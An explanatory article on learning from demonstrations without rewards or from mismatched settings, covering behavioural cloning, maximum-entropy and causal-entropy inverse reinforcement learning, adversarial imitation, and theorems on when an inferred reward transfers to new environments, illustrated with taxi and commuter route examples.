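# Learning from human demonstrations that lack rewards or come from a different task or environment

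## Demonstrations without rewards and from mismatched settings

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from records of a skilled agent's behaviour, such as a driver's routes or a game player's keystrokes. Engineers use it when the behaviour they want is easier to show than to program. Each record, called a demonstration, is a sequence of states and usually actions. The person or program that produced it is the demonstrator. Papers often call the demonstrator an "expert", though it may be less skilled than that word implies.

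The main alternative to learning from demonstrations is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that scores each step. Records of human demonstrations rarely include rewards. The person may also have had a different goal from the one set for the machine, or have acted with a different body or in a different place. What a program can still learn from a demonstration depends on which of these problems it has.

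### The decision problem

Both approaches share one formal model, the Markov decision process. In the notation of Pshikhachev, Egorov, Ivanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations*, it has five parts:

- S, the set of states. For a taxi, a state might hold the cab's position, its destination and the time of day.
- A, the set of actions, such as the turns available at a junction.
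- T, the dynamics: the rule that gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s.
- r, the reward, which assigns a number r(s, a) to each action in each state and so defines the task.
- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal is to learn a policy with a high expected return, where r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … is the discounted sum of rewards. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which slightly favors policies that reach the reward sooner.

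Demonstrations can enter this picture in three ways.

**Behavioural cloning** uses supervised learning to train a policy to give high probability to the demonstrator's action in each recorded state, by maximising the sum of log π(a | s) over the recorded state-action pairs. It needs neither a reward nor knowledge of the dynamics. Its well-known weakness is drift, which arises because the training error covers only states the demonstrator visited, while the finished policy visits whatever states its own actions lead to. For example, if a policy cloned from a taxi driver takes one wrong turn, it can reach a street the driver never used, where it has no example to follow and its errors accumulate.

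In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell defined **inverse reinforcement learning** (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train a policy on the inferred reward. The Gradient's article *Learning from humans* quotes their view that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Infinitely many rewards make the same policy optimal, so every IRL method needs an extra rule for choosing among them. It also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the demonstrator's reward produces behaviour. The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator behaves perfectly optimally, which is unlikely for people.

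**Reinforcement learning with demonstrations** keeps the learner's own reward and uses the demonstrations to speed up the search. This matters most when rewards are sparse, because a learner that explores at random may never find the long sequence of actions that earns one. Pshikhachev and colleagues sort the methods by where the demonstrations are used: in the stored experience the learner trains on, in the training objective as an added incentive or constraint to imitate, or in pretraining before reinforcement learning starts. Terminology in this area is inconsistent. Pshikhachev and colleagues reserve "learning from demonstrations" for this use, in which each recorded step normally carries its reward, while Murphy uses the same phrase as a synonym for imitation without any reward.

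### Four cases and one taxi driver

Let the demonstrator have reward r_D and dynamics T_D, and the learner r_L and T_L. The demonstrator's policy is suited to r_D and T_D, but the learner needs one suited to r_L and T_L. Cloning estimates the demonstrator's policy, which depends on both r_D and T_D. IRL is meant to separate their effects and recover only r_D.

In an invented example, a taxi driver drives between a city's station and its airport. The tunnel takes 20 minutes and has a $6 toll, while the ring road takes 26 minutes and is free. The driver pays tolls out of pocket and estimates that each minute costs 50 cents in lost fares. The tunnel therefore costs the driver $16 and the ring road $13, so the cab's GPS log shows the ring road every time. A driverless cab must learn from that log.

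| Case | What the driverless cab faces | What breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward missing | The same roads and the same goal as the driver's. The log holds positions and turns but no costs. | Any method that needs a score for each recorded step. Cloning and IRL both still lead to the ring road, which is right. |
| Reward different | The same roads, but passengers want the fastest trip whatever the toll. The tunnel is right. | Cloning copies the ring road. IRL recovers the driver's thrift and picks the ring road too. |
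| Environment different | The driver's goal, but roadworks add 10 minutes to the ring road. It now costs $18, so the tunnel is right. | Cloning stays on the ring road. IRL can replan and switch to the tunnel, provided it inferred a good enough price for a minute. |
| Both different | The roadworks, a new bridge that takes 16 minutes and costs $9, and passengers who want speed. The bridge is right. | Cloning takes the ring road. IRL replans with the driver's costs and takes the tunnel, at $16 against $17 for the bridge. |

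**Missing rewards** are the mildest case. If engineers can write the reward as a formula over states and actions, they can compute the missing values from the log afterwards. This becomes difficult when nobody can write the formula, or when it depends on something the log left out, such as who paid the toll. Murphy names car driving and conversation as tasks for which a good reward is hard to design.

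In the reward different case, also called reward mismatch, IRL can correctly recover the demonstrator's reward, but that reward is the wrong goal for the learner. Ten thousand more airport runs would sharpen the estimate of the driver's thrift without bringing the cab closer to what its passengers want, so the learner's goal has to come from somewhere other than the log. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of methods that learn from travel records, argues that transport analysts should keep the traveller's preference separate from the operator's objective. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed log without new trials, optimises whatever objective the operator supplies and does not model what travellers prefer.

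Giving the learner the right goal is also not enough. The driver never took the tunnel, so the log doesn't show how long it takes. The learner has to extrapolate about actions the data don't cover, which Tran and colleagues list among the standing risks of learning from fixed logs. When the demonstrator had a different goal, the missing actions tend to be the ones that matter for the learner's goal.

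Inferring a person's goal from their behaviour can also mislead, because the same behaviour can have different causes. A detour around a toll road could reflect price sensitivity, a school deadline, lack of access to a vehicle, incomplete information, a gap in the satellite record or congestion caused by other travellers. A flexible enough reward model can represent all six as a preference.

In the **environment different** case, or environment mismatch, the situation reverses, and the goal still applies but the demonstrated actions do not. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a driving example in which cloning learns to turn right at one particular intersection, while IRL learns to prefer faster roads with fewer stop signs. Only the preference is useful on a new map. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form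 Reward Centroids* (2025) describes a cloned policy that repeats the demonstrator's choice in every state the demonstrator visited and picks actions at random everywhere else. In a new environment, such a policy may produce what the paper calls "quite meaningless behaviors".

The usual remedy is to infer the reward in the source environment, where the demonstrations took place, and then train a policy to optimise it in the target environment, where the learner must act. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with two decision processes that have the same states, actions and reward but may have different dynamics. The target policy is not trained to imitate the source policy. Because the set-up assumes a shared reward, the remedy does not address a reward mismatch.

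The ambiguity of IRL can cause mistakes even with a shared reward, as in the taxi example. Suppose the learner already knows that the driver weighs minutes against tolls, but not how much the driver values a minute. The driver's choice of the ring road (26 minutes, free) over the tunnel (20 minutes, $6) shows that this value is less than a dollar, and any figure from zero to a dollar fits the log equally well. Once the roadworks begin, the tunnel is the better road if a minute is worth more than 37.5 cents, and the ring road is better if it is worth less. A learner that settled on 30 cents would match every trip in the log but then drive through the roadworks, even if the driver would take the tunnel.

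*A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes environment mismatches in dynamics, in viewpoint and in embodiment, which means the body that acts. Standard imitation trains on pairs of states and actions, and the survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) notes that this requires the learner and demonstrator to have all three in common. In practice, it adds, even two robots of the same make will not have identical dynamics. Cloning fails most completely when embodiment differs. A lorry too tall for the tunnel can still copy a taxi driver's steering, but a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper has no action that corresponds to the movement of a human thumb, so someone has to supply a translation before it can copy anything. Researchers call methods for handling such mismatches cross-domain imitation.

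When only the environment differs, the learner should therefore trust the inferred goal and distrust the actions. When only the reward differs, it should discard the inferred goal but perhaps keep the actions as hints, since they still work in its environment and reveal something about the dynamics. When both differ, neither the demonstrator's policy nor the demonstrator's reward carries over unchanged, so the learner needs its own reward and a way to translate the behaviour. How much the demonstration adds then depends on what the two settings share. The learner can't tell from the log which of the four cases applies, because the log shows a cab on the ring road in each.

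### The claim that these cases matter most

Pshikhachev and colleagues developed a method for reinforcement learning with demonstrations. It fills the learner's memory with demonstrations and favours those that earned high returns, so the reward must be recorded at every step. They consider this a drawback because it limits the method in "the most interesting cases", where a human expert supplies the demonstrations, "possibly optimizing a different reward or acting in a different environment". In support, they cite Ziebart and colleagues (2008) on drivers' routes, Chentanez and colleagues (2018) on motion capture, Scheller, Schraner and Vogel (2020) on the game Minecraft, and Pearce and Zhu (2021) on the shooting game Counter-Strike.

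The claim is a single sentence meant to motivate a variant of the algorithm that doesn't need logged rewards, and they do not argue for it at length. It is also loosely worded. The word "possibly" leaves room for human demonstrations with no mismatch, in which only the reward is missing. "Interesting" could mean that such records are the most common or that a learner stands to gain the most from them, and evidence for one of these needn't support the other.

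People leave records of skilled behaviour everywhere but almost never score them. Someone who films themselves chopping an onion, for example, doesn't rate each stroke of the knife. Zare and colleagues contrast this abundance with the usual way of collecting data in robotics, where an operator steers the robot remotely or moves its joints by hand. That takes considerable skill, and it limits useful demonstrations to those recorded under artificial conditions. Online video covers a wide range of activities, from weaving to swimming, and methods that don't need recorded actions can learn from it. The drawback is that the people in the videos vary a great deal in skill.

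The reason for doubt is that engineers can commission demonstrations that match the robot and the task. A company that wants a robot to load dishwashers can hire operators to load dishwashers with that robot. Someone can mark each attempt as a success or a failure, which supplies at least a coarse reward. *Any2Act* (2026) illustrates the work that matching saves. This robot-learning system uses recordings of an operator steering the robot itself without converting them. It also draws on human video, hand-held grippers and other robots, but each of these sources needs its own translation, and most lack the actions of the robot that will do the work. Even after translation, the hand-held gripper remains visible in the images, and the converted motion contains tracking errors.

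Mismatched recordings may be plentiful and still not matter much if a modest budget buys enough matched ones. That depends on how many hours of somebody else's video are as useful as one hour on the right robot, and the answer could easily differ between driving, games and kitchen work. Commissioned demonstrations can also come from the wrong environment. In Hao and colleagues' motivating example, engineers who want a policy for city streets record drivers on a closed test track.

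## How maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour

If a reward function gives zero to every action in every state, all policies earn the same return, so all are optimal. As The Gradient points out, the all-zero reward is therefore a possible answer to every IRL problem. Ng and Russell called the general difficulty "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Among the rewards that made the observed policy optimal, they looked for one under which the demonstrator's action beat the next-best action by a wide margin, and added a penalty that kept most states' rewards at zero.

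These rules of thumb still assume that the demonstrator is optimal under some informative reward. Someone who takes the faster of two roads four days out of five doesn't fit that assumption. If the roads differ in value, one of the choices is a mistake, and if they don't, the reward can't explain why the person usually takes the faster one.

### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004) pursue a different goal in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each state by a list of k numbers, its features φ(s), and assume the reward is a weighted sum of these features, w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. In highway driving, one feature might record whether the car has just hit something and another whether it is in the middle lane.

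A policy's feature expectation μ(π) is the discounted sum of these features, averaged over the trips the policy produces. Because the reward is linear, the policy's expected return is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected return for every possible w, so a learner can match the demonstrator's return without knowing the demonstrator's w. If the feature expectations differ by a distance ε, the expected returns differ by at most ε, provided the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

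Their algorithm keeps a growing list of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, trains an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls below ε. If the demonstrator's feature expectations lie between those of several policies, the learner can mix these policies by picking one at random before each trip and following it to the end.

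Abbeel and Ng also proved that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 22 features, a 5% chance of failure and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return, that comes to about 30,000 trips. This is a worst-case figure, and real problems may need far fewer.

Feature matching is also ambiguous, because different ways of choosing routes can produce the same average. Suppose three roads take 10, 20 and 30 minutes and the average recorded trip takes 20. Sending every driver down the 20-minute road matches that average, but so does sending half down each of the other two, or a third down each of the three.

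### From entropy to reward weights

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the choice using a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, which is to take the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this choice adds no preference that the facts don't require. In the three-road example, it assigns each road a probability of one third.

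Let f(ζ) be the sum of the features along a path ζ, and let f̃ be the average of those sums over the demonstrations. The task is to choose path probabilities P(ζ) that maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint, θ for the features and λ for the total, and sets the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

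−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + λ = 0

Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all paths.

The multipliers θ, which enforce the constraints, also act as reward weights, so the total reward of a path is θ·f(ζ). Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.72 times as likely. The model therefore describes a demonstrator who makes mistakes, but whose mistakes become exponentially rarer the more reward they lose.

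To find θ, the learner maximises the average log-probability of the recorded paths, which is L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ). Its gradient is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ | θ) f(ζ),

the observed feature counts minus the counts the model expects. If the recorded drivers cover fewer miles of local road than the model expects, the weight on local roads falls. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so the features match. When actions have certain outcomes, L(θ) has no false peaks on which the search could get stuck.

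### A calculation with two routes

Suppose commuters choose between route A, which takes 20 minutes, and route B, which takes 30, and that 80% choose A. If time is the only feature, the observed average is 22 minutes. With a weight of zero, the model splits commuters evenly and expects 25 minutes. The gradient is 22 − 25 = −3, so the time weight moves below zero. It settles where the model gives A four times the probability of B:

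exp(20θ) / exp(30θ) = 4, so θ = −ln(4)/10 ≈ −0.139 per minute.

For the taxi driver who always took the ring road, the likelihood would keep rising as the weights grew, because no finite weight gives a route a probability of exactly 1. The learner would need a penalty on large weights to keep them finite.

Suppose route B also has a toll, and the reward has a feature that counts tolls. The slower route is now also the more expensive one, so we can't tell from the log whether commuters dislike delay or tolls. Every pair of weights for which 10 × (time weight) + (toll weight) = −ln(4) fits their choices perfectly. But these pairs predict different choices in a city where the 20-minute route has the toll and the 30-minute route is free.

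| Time weight, per minute | Toll weight | Share on the fast route, first city | Share on the fast route, new city |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.139 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| −0.069 | −0.693 | 80% | 50% |
| 0 | −1.386 | 80% | 20% |

Recording more commuters in the first city wouldn't help. The entropy principle doesn't help either, because it selects a single distribution over paths, and all three rows produce that distribution. The weights then depend on details of the optimiser. If the engineer enters times in minutes and runs plain gradient ascent from zero, the weights end up near the first row and predict that 80% will take the fast route in the new city. With the same times in hours, they end up near the last row and predict 21%. The effect of a penalty on large weights depends on the units in much the same way.

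Some ambiguities in the reward are harmless because they don't change the optimal policy. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that this is true of rescaling the reward and of potential shaping, which adds terms that leave the ranking of policies intact. Other differences between rewards do change the optimal policy, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached.

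### Computing the expected counts

The number of paths through a road network grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all quickly becomes impractical. Ziebart and colleagues, who developed the method to model the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, instead make two passes over the states.

The backward pass starts at the destination. For each state s, it computes Z(s), the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from s to the destination.

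1. Set Z = 1 at the destination.
2. For each action a in each state s, compute Z(s, a) = exp(θ·f(s)) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) Z(s′), summing over the possible next states s′. Add up the results for all actions to get Z(s). Repeat until the values have spread back through the network.
3. Set the probability of each action to π(a | s) = Z(s, a) / Z(s).

The forward pass follows those probabilities from the start of the trip.

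4. Set D₁(s) to the probability that the trip starts in s.
5. Compute the probability of being in each state one step later: Dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ Dₜ(s) π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a), summing over s and a.
6. Add up Dₜ(s) over all steps to get D(s), the expected number of visits to s.

The expected feature counts are Σ D(s) f(s). The learner subtracts them from the observed counts, uses the difference to adjust θ, and runs both passes again. Trips to different destinations need separate passes but can share one set of weights.

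### Whole paths or single actions

Earlier probabilistic methods, including Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL (2007), modelled each action separately. They made the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)), where Q* is the return from taking that action and then behaving optimally. Ziebart and colleagues compare this approach with maximum-entropy IRL using three paths that connect the same two points and have equal rewards. Paths 1 and 2 share a road before forking, while path 3 takes a separate road from the start.

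The maximum-entropy model gives each of the three paths a probability of one third. Its backward pass counts two paths beyond the shared road and one beyond the other, so the shared road gets a probability of two thirds. An action-by-action model compares only the best continuation of each road. These are equally good, so each road gets one half, which gives path 3 a probability of one half and paths 1 and 2 one quarter each. The action-by-action probabilities change on the return trip, although the roads and rewards stay the same. Under this model, the best policy may not be the most probable one.

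Fitting an action-by-action model is also harder. The search can get stuck at a local maximum, and the fitted model has no performance guarantee (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*).

The case for the path model rests on its consistency and its guarantee, which don't establish that people choose among whole paths. If paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a park they pass, a driver might well choose between two roads first and think about the park later, and the 50/25/25 split would then be the better prediction. Which model predicts drivers better is an empirical question.

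### Random outcomes and causal entropy

The backward pass includes the dynamics T, so it also runs when an action can have several outcomes. In that setting, the 2008 method approximates a path's probability by multiplying exp(θ·f(ζ)) by the probability of each chance event along the path and dividing by a normalising constant. This assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that the same constant applies however the chance events turn out.

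This formula wrongly assumes that the demonstrator can give up some reward to get a lucky outcome. A path that depends on a coin toss loses only log 2 ≈ 0.69 units of reward, so a large enough reward for winning the toss outweighs the penalty. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with a choice between a safe path and a shortcut that ends badly half the time.

Suppose the safe path returns 1 and the shortcut returns 3 or −100 with equal probability. The safe path's weight is e¹ ≈ 2.7, and the shortcut's is ½e³ + ½e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10.0. The model therefore predicts that 79% of people will take the shortcut, although its average return is −48.5. The same error distorts inference. A learner trained on sensible people avoiding the shortcut may infer that they care little about the prize, when they are avoiding the risk.

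Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by changing which entropy the learner maximises. The entropy of a whole path comes partly from the demonstrator's choices and partly from the environment's randomness. Maximising the total gives what *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy" to policies that lead to unpredictable places. Causal entropy keeps only the demonstrator's part, the expected sum of −log π(aₜ | sₜ). Each action depends only on what the demonstrator has seen so far, because a driver can't react to a traffic jam before it forms.

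With the same feature constraints as before, and no discounting, the solution is

- Q(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)
- V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over actions
- π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Replacing the log-sum-exp in the second line with a plain maximum gives value iteration, the standard way to compute an optimal policy. The first line fixes the 2008 method's flaw by averaging V over the possible outcomes. The 2008 method averaged exp(V), which let one lucky outcome dominate. The shortcut now has Q = ½ × 3 + ½ × (−100) = −48.5, compared with 1 for the safe path, so the model predicts that almost nobody takes it.

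When every action has only one possible outcome, there is nothing to average and the two methods are identical, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also notes. The correction therefore matters for a robot whose grip sometimes slips, but not for a road map on which each turn leads to a known street.

Gleave and Toyer described the causal version in 2022 as the most popular formulation of IRL. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends it to large populations in which each member responds to the population's overall behaviour.

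### What the guarantee covers

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies to maximum-entropy IRL. Once the expected features match, the learner's policy has the same expected return as the demonstrator's, whatever the true weights are. In the first city, a learner that sends 80% of commuters down A and 20% down B averages 22 minutes and 0.2 tolls per trip. The commuters have the same averages, so they and the learner score equally under any weighting of minutes and tolls.

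This holds even when the demonstrations are poor. Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal version on a simulated helicopter, using five recordings of a hovering controller with added noise. Maximum margin planning, a rival method, looks for a cost function under which the demonstrations beat every alternative. It did badly because no cost function had an optimal flight that matched the noisy ones. The maximum-causal-entropy model matched the demonstrations' average performance by design. A controller that then optimised the inferred cost did at least as well under the true cost, and often better. That improvement is guaranteed only in settings where the cost is quadratic, as it was here.

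The guarantee depends on the reward being linear in the chosen features. If commuters also care about scenery and no feature records it, matching their minutes and tolls may not match their satisfaction. Abbeel and Ng showed that the loss grows in proportion to the largest part of the reward that the features miss, so a small omission does limited harm. An engineer can replace the weighted sum with a neural network and train it by maximizing the same likelihood. Gleave and Toyer report that this seems to work well in practice, but the feature-matching argument no longer applies.

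The guarantee also applies only in the source environment. In the new city, the average trip takes 22 minutes only if 80% of commuters take the fast route, which brings the average number of tolls to 0.8. Keeping that average at 0.2 limits the fast route to 20% of commuters and makes the average trip 28 minutes. No policy matches both averages, so the learner has to rely on the inferred weights, and the guarantee does not ensure that these are correct.

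A reward mismatch is different because the guarantee holds for any true weights, including the learner's own if its reward uses the same features. But it ensures only that the learner matches the score that the demonstrator's behaviour earns on the learner's goal. Passengers who care only about speed would get an average trip of 22 minutes, even though a 20-minute route was available.

### Adversarial imitation

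Each adjustment of the weights in maximum-entropy IRL requires solving a new planning problem, which takes a lot of computation in large environments. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why a learner should infer a reward if it only aims to imitate. They started from maximum causal entropy IRL, written in terms of costs (negative rewards), and worked out which policy results from running IRL and then reinforcement learning on the inferred cost.

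Their answer uses the occupancy measure ρ(s, a), the discounted frequency with which a policy visits state s and takes action a there. If the cost can be any function of state and action, and nothing penalises complicated costs, the final policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The costs are the multipliers that enforce this match, as θ was above. Feature matching is the special case in which the costs must be weighted sums of a few features.

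Exact matching is a bad idea with limited data, because it forbids every state and action that happens to be missing from the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a penalty on costs that leads to a softer comparison. They train a classifier D(s, a) to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, while the policy learns to fool it. The policy minimises, and the classifier maximises,

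E_learner[log D(s, a)] + E_demonstrator[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π),

where H(π) is the causal entropy and λ sets its importance. Training alternates between improving the classifier and taking a reinforcement learning step with log D as the cost. With the best possible classifier, the first two terms measure how far apart the two occupancy measures are.

Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning on the true cost, and the learner worked in the same environment, so the tests involved no mismatch. On a simulated humanoid, behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance, while the adversarial method equalled the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, Reacher, which was also the only task where they gave the entropy term a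 nonzero weight λ. The method needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice, roughly as much as reinforcement learning needed to train the demonstrators.

Later work has extended the approach to other settings, including imitation with several agents at once in *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026). But because the approach skips the separate reward inference, its results are harder to reuse when the environment changes. If training succeeds completely, the classifier can't distinguish the learner from the demonstrator and outputs ½ for every state-action pair they visit. It then scores all those actions equally, so an engineer can't use it to plan a route around new roadworks. A later variant, adversarial IRL, restructures the classifier so that training also yields a reward function.

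## Theorems on reusing an inferred reward in a different environment

In the commuter example, many pairs of weights for time and tolls fitted the first city perfectly but gave different results in the second. A wider choice of routes in the first city could have resolved this ambiguity. But when the reward can be any function of state and action, another ambiguity remains in every environment, and it limits when a learner can safely reuse an inferred reward elsewhere.

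### Potential shaping

In a 1999 result that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, build on, Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to change a reward without changing the best policy. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its reward. Over a trip that starts in s₀, the additions come to

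[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

because every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. All trips from s₀ change by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

The cancellation works under any dynamics if the reward may depend on the next state. But IRL usually infers a table r(s, a), which has no entry for the next state. In that form the change is

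r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s), summing over s′.

This formula contains the old dynamics T. If the dynamics change, the table keeps its old numbers and the terms may no longer cancel.

Take the taxi driver again, for whom the ring road costs $13 and the tunnel $16. Suppose a left turn outside the station leads to the ring road and a right turn leads to the tunnel. A learner could infer a reward that charges $10 for the right turn and makes the tunnel $10 cheaper. Nobody can reach the tunnel without turning right, so the two errors cancel and both routes keep their true cost. (In the formula, Φ is −10 at the tunnel entrance and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting.)

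Then the city rebuilds the junction so that left leads to the tunnel and right leads to the ring road. The learner now calculates a cost of $6 for the tunnel and $23 for the ring road, so it takes the tunnel. The driver's true costs are still $16 for the tunnel and $13 for the ring road.

### What one environment leaves open

Recording more trips before the rebuilding wouldn't have helped. The maximum-causal-entropy model describes a demonstrator who maximises the discounted reward plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of each choice. The temperature λ sets how noisy the choices are. Cao and colleagues assume that the learner knows λ, the dynamics, the discount factor and even the demonstrator's exact policy π. They prove that for any function v(s) there is exactly one reward that makes π optimal and gives each state the value v(s):

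r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Since v is arbitrary, so is a large part of the reward. Switching from one v to another changes the reward by potential shaping, with Φ equal to the old v minus the new one.

The same conclusion follows from counting unknowns in a problem with 10 states and 5 actions, where a reward has 50 entries. The policy has four independent probabilities per state, because the five must sum to 1, so it supplies 40 constraints and leaves 10 degrees of freedom, one per state. Cao and colleagues simulated a problem of this size and fitted a reward to one policy from six random starting points. The fitted policy differed from the true one by only about 0.0001, but the fitted rewards were wrong.

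Adding the same constant to every entry of the reward leaves the best policy unchanged under all dynamics, so the learner need not identify that constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite their earlier proof that exact transfer to a full range of new dynamics requires knowing the reward up to a constant. With one demonstrator and no restriction on the reward, exact transfer fails even if that range covers only tiny changes.

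### Adding environments

Demonstrations from a second environment can make it possible to identify the weights. In the first city, where 80% of commuters took the fast, free route, the data gave only one equation, 10 × (time weight) + (toll weight) = −1.386. Suppose the same commuters move to the second city, where the fast route has the toll, and half of them take it. The two routes must then be equally attractive, so 10 × (time weight) = (toll weight). Only one pair of weights satisfies both equations: −0.069 per minute and −0.693 per toll.

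In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner choose the environments. They assume that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal and that the reward depends only on the state. The demonstrations show which action is best but not by how much, so the learner can't recover the scale of the reward or an added constant. Amin and Singh treat these as a choice of units and ask how quickly the learner can find the rest of the reward.

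If the learner may impose any dynamics at all, it can proceed in two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the demonstrator either stay put or switch to the other state in the pair. The choice reveals which state is better. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and a similar search finds the worst.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability p and to the best with probability 1 − p. Adjust p until the demonstrator is indifferent, which places the state on a scale from worst to best.

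Each environment tests many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and an accuracy of 1%, about 20 environments are enough.

No one can make a real driver jump between arbitrary places, so Amin and Singh also study a learner that must choose from a fixed set of environments. The learner picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards, observes the demonstrator there, and repeats. This rule needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy.

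A maze illustrates the idea. A demonstrator who always walks to square x might also like square y, which lies on the way. Moving the walls can reveal that the demonstrator prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away. In simulated 10 × 10 mazes whose largest reward was 10, the best method that used a single maze misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

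Cao and colleagues showed that two environments are typically enough to determine the reward, even if it depends on the action and nobody chose the environments for this purpose. Each demonstrator's policy gives a formula for the shared reward, and each formula has its own unknown v. Setting the two formulas equal gives one equation for each state-action pair, with two unknowns for each state. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant.

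Two demonstrators in the same environment can also suffice if their discount factors differ. A policy depends on both the immediate reward of an action and the value of where it leads, and the discount factor changes their relative weight. In the simulation with 10 states, the first demonstrator had a discount factor of 0.95. Adding a second with a discount factor of 0.25, which gives a reward three steps away only 1/64 of its full weight, cut the errors by a factor of about ten. A deadline can have a similar effect with a single demonstrator. The last choice before the deadline depends only on the immediate reward and a known final payoff, while earlier choices also depend on what comes later.

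### A condition that engineers can check

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a test for whether two environments differ enough. For each action a, let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments, let γ₁ and γ₂ be the discount factors, and let I be the identity matrix. Place I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side, then stack the resulting blocks for all actions. The demonstrators determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The matrix has 2|S| columns, one for each unknown value, and the required rank is one less because the harmless constant remains undetermined.

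The rank was the required 35 in all 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states. Two versions of a 100-square grid also met the rank condition, one with 20% of the agent's moves random and the other with 40%.

But some problems fail the test no matter how many demonstrators there are. Suppose part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does. A driver who loves sunshine and one who is indifferent to it would take the same routes, because driving doesn't change the weather, so we can't infer from the log how much a driver likes sunshine.

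That gap doesn't matter if nobody can change the weather in the new environment either. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for transfer to one target environment. Two source environments are enough if a third demonstrator, acting in the target, would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a 400-state grid with changing winds, four demonstrators were enough to infer a reward that transferred to other wind patterns.

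The same happened in a model of a company deciding how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates at random. The rank was 552, below the required 799, yet the inferred reward produced the right policy when the fluctuations were much larger than in the demonstrations. Restricting the learner to rewards that are weighted sums of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and investment) allowed it to recover the reward exactly.

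### Rewards that depend only on the state

Restricting the reward can also remove the need for a second demonstrator. Most shaping changes would give different rewards to different actions in the same state, which is impossible if the reward depends only on the state. Fu, Luo and Levine relied on this idea in 2018 for adversarial IRL. Cao and colleagues found the 2018 conditions imprecise and proved a corrected version.

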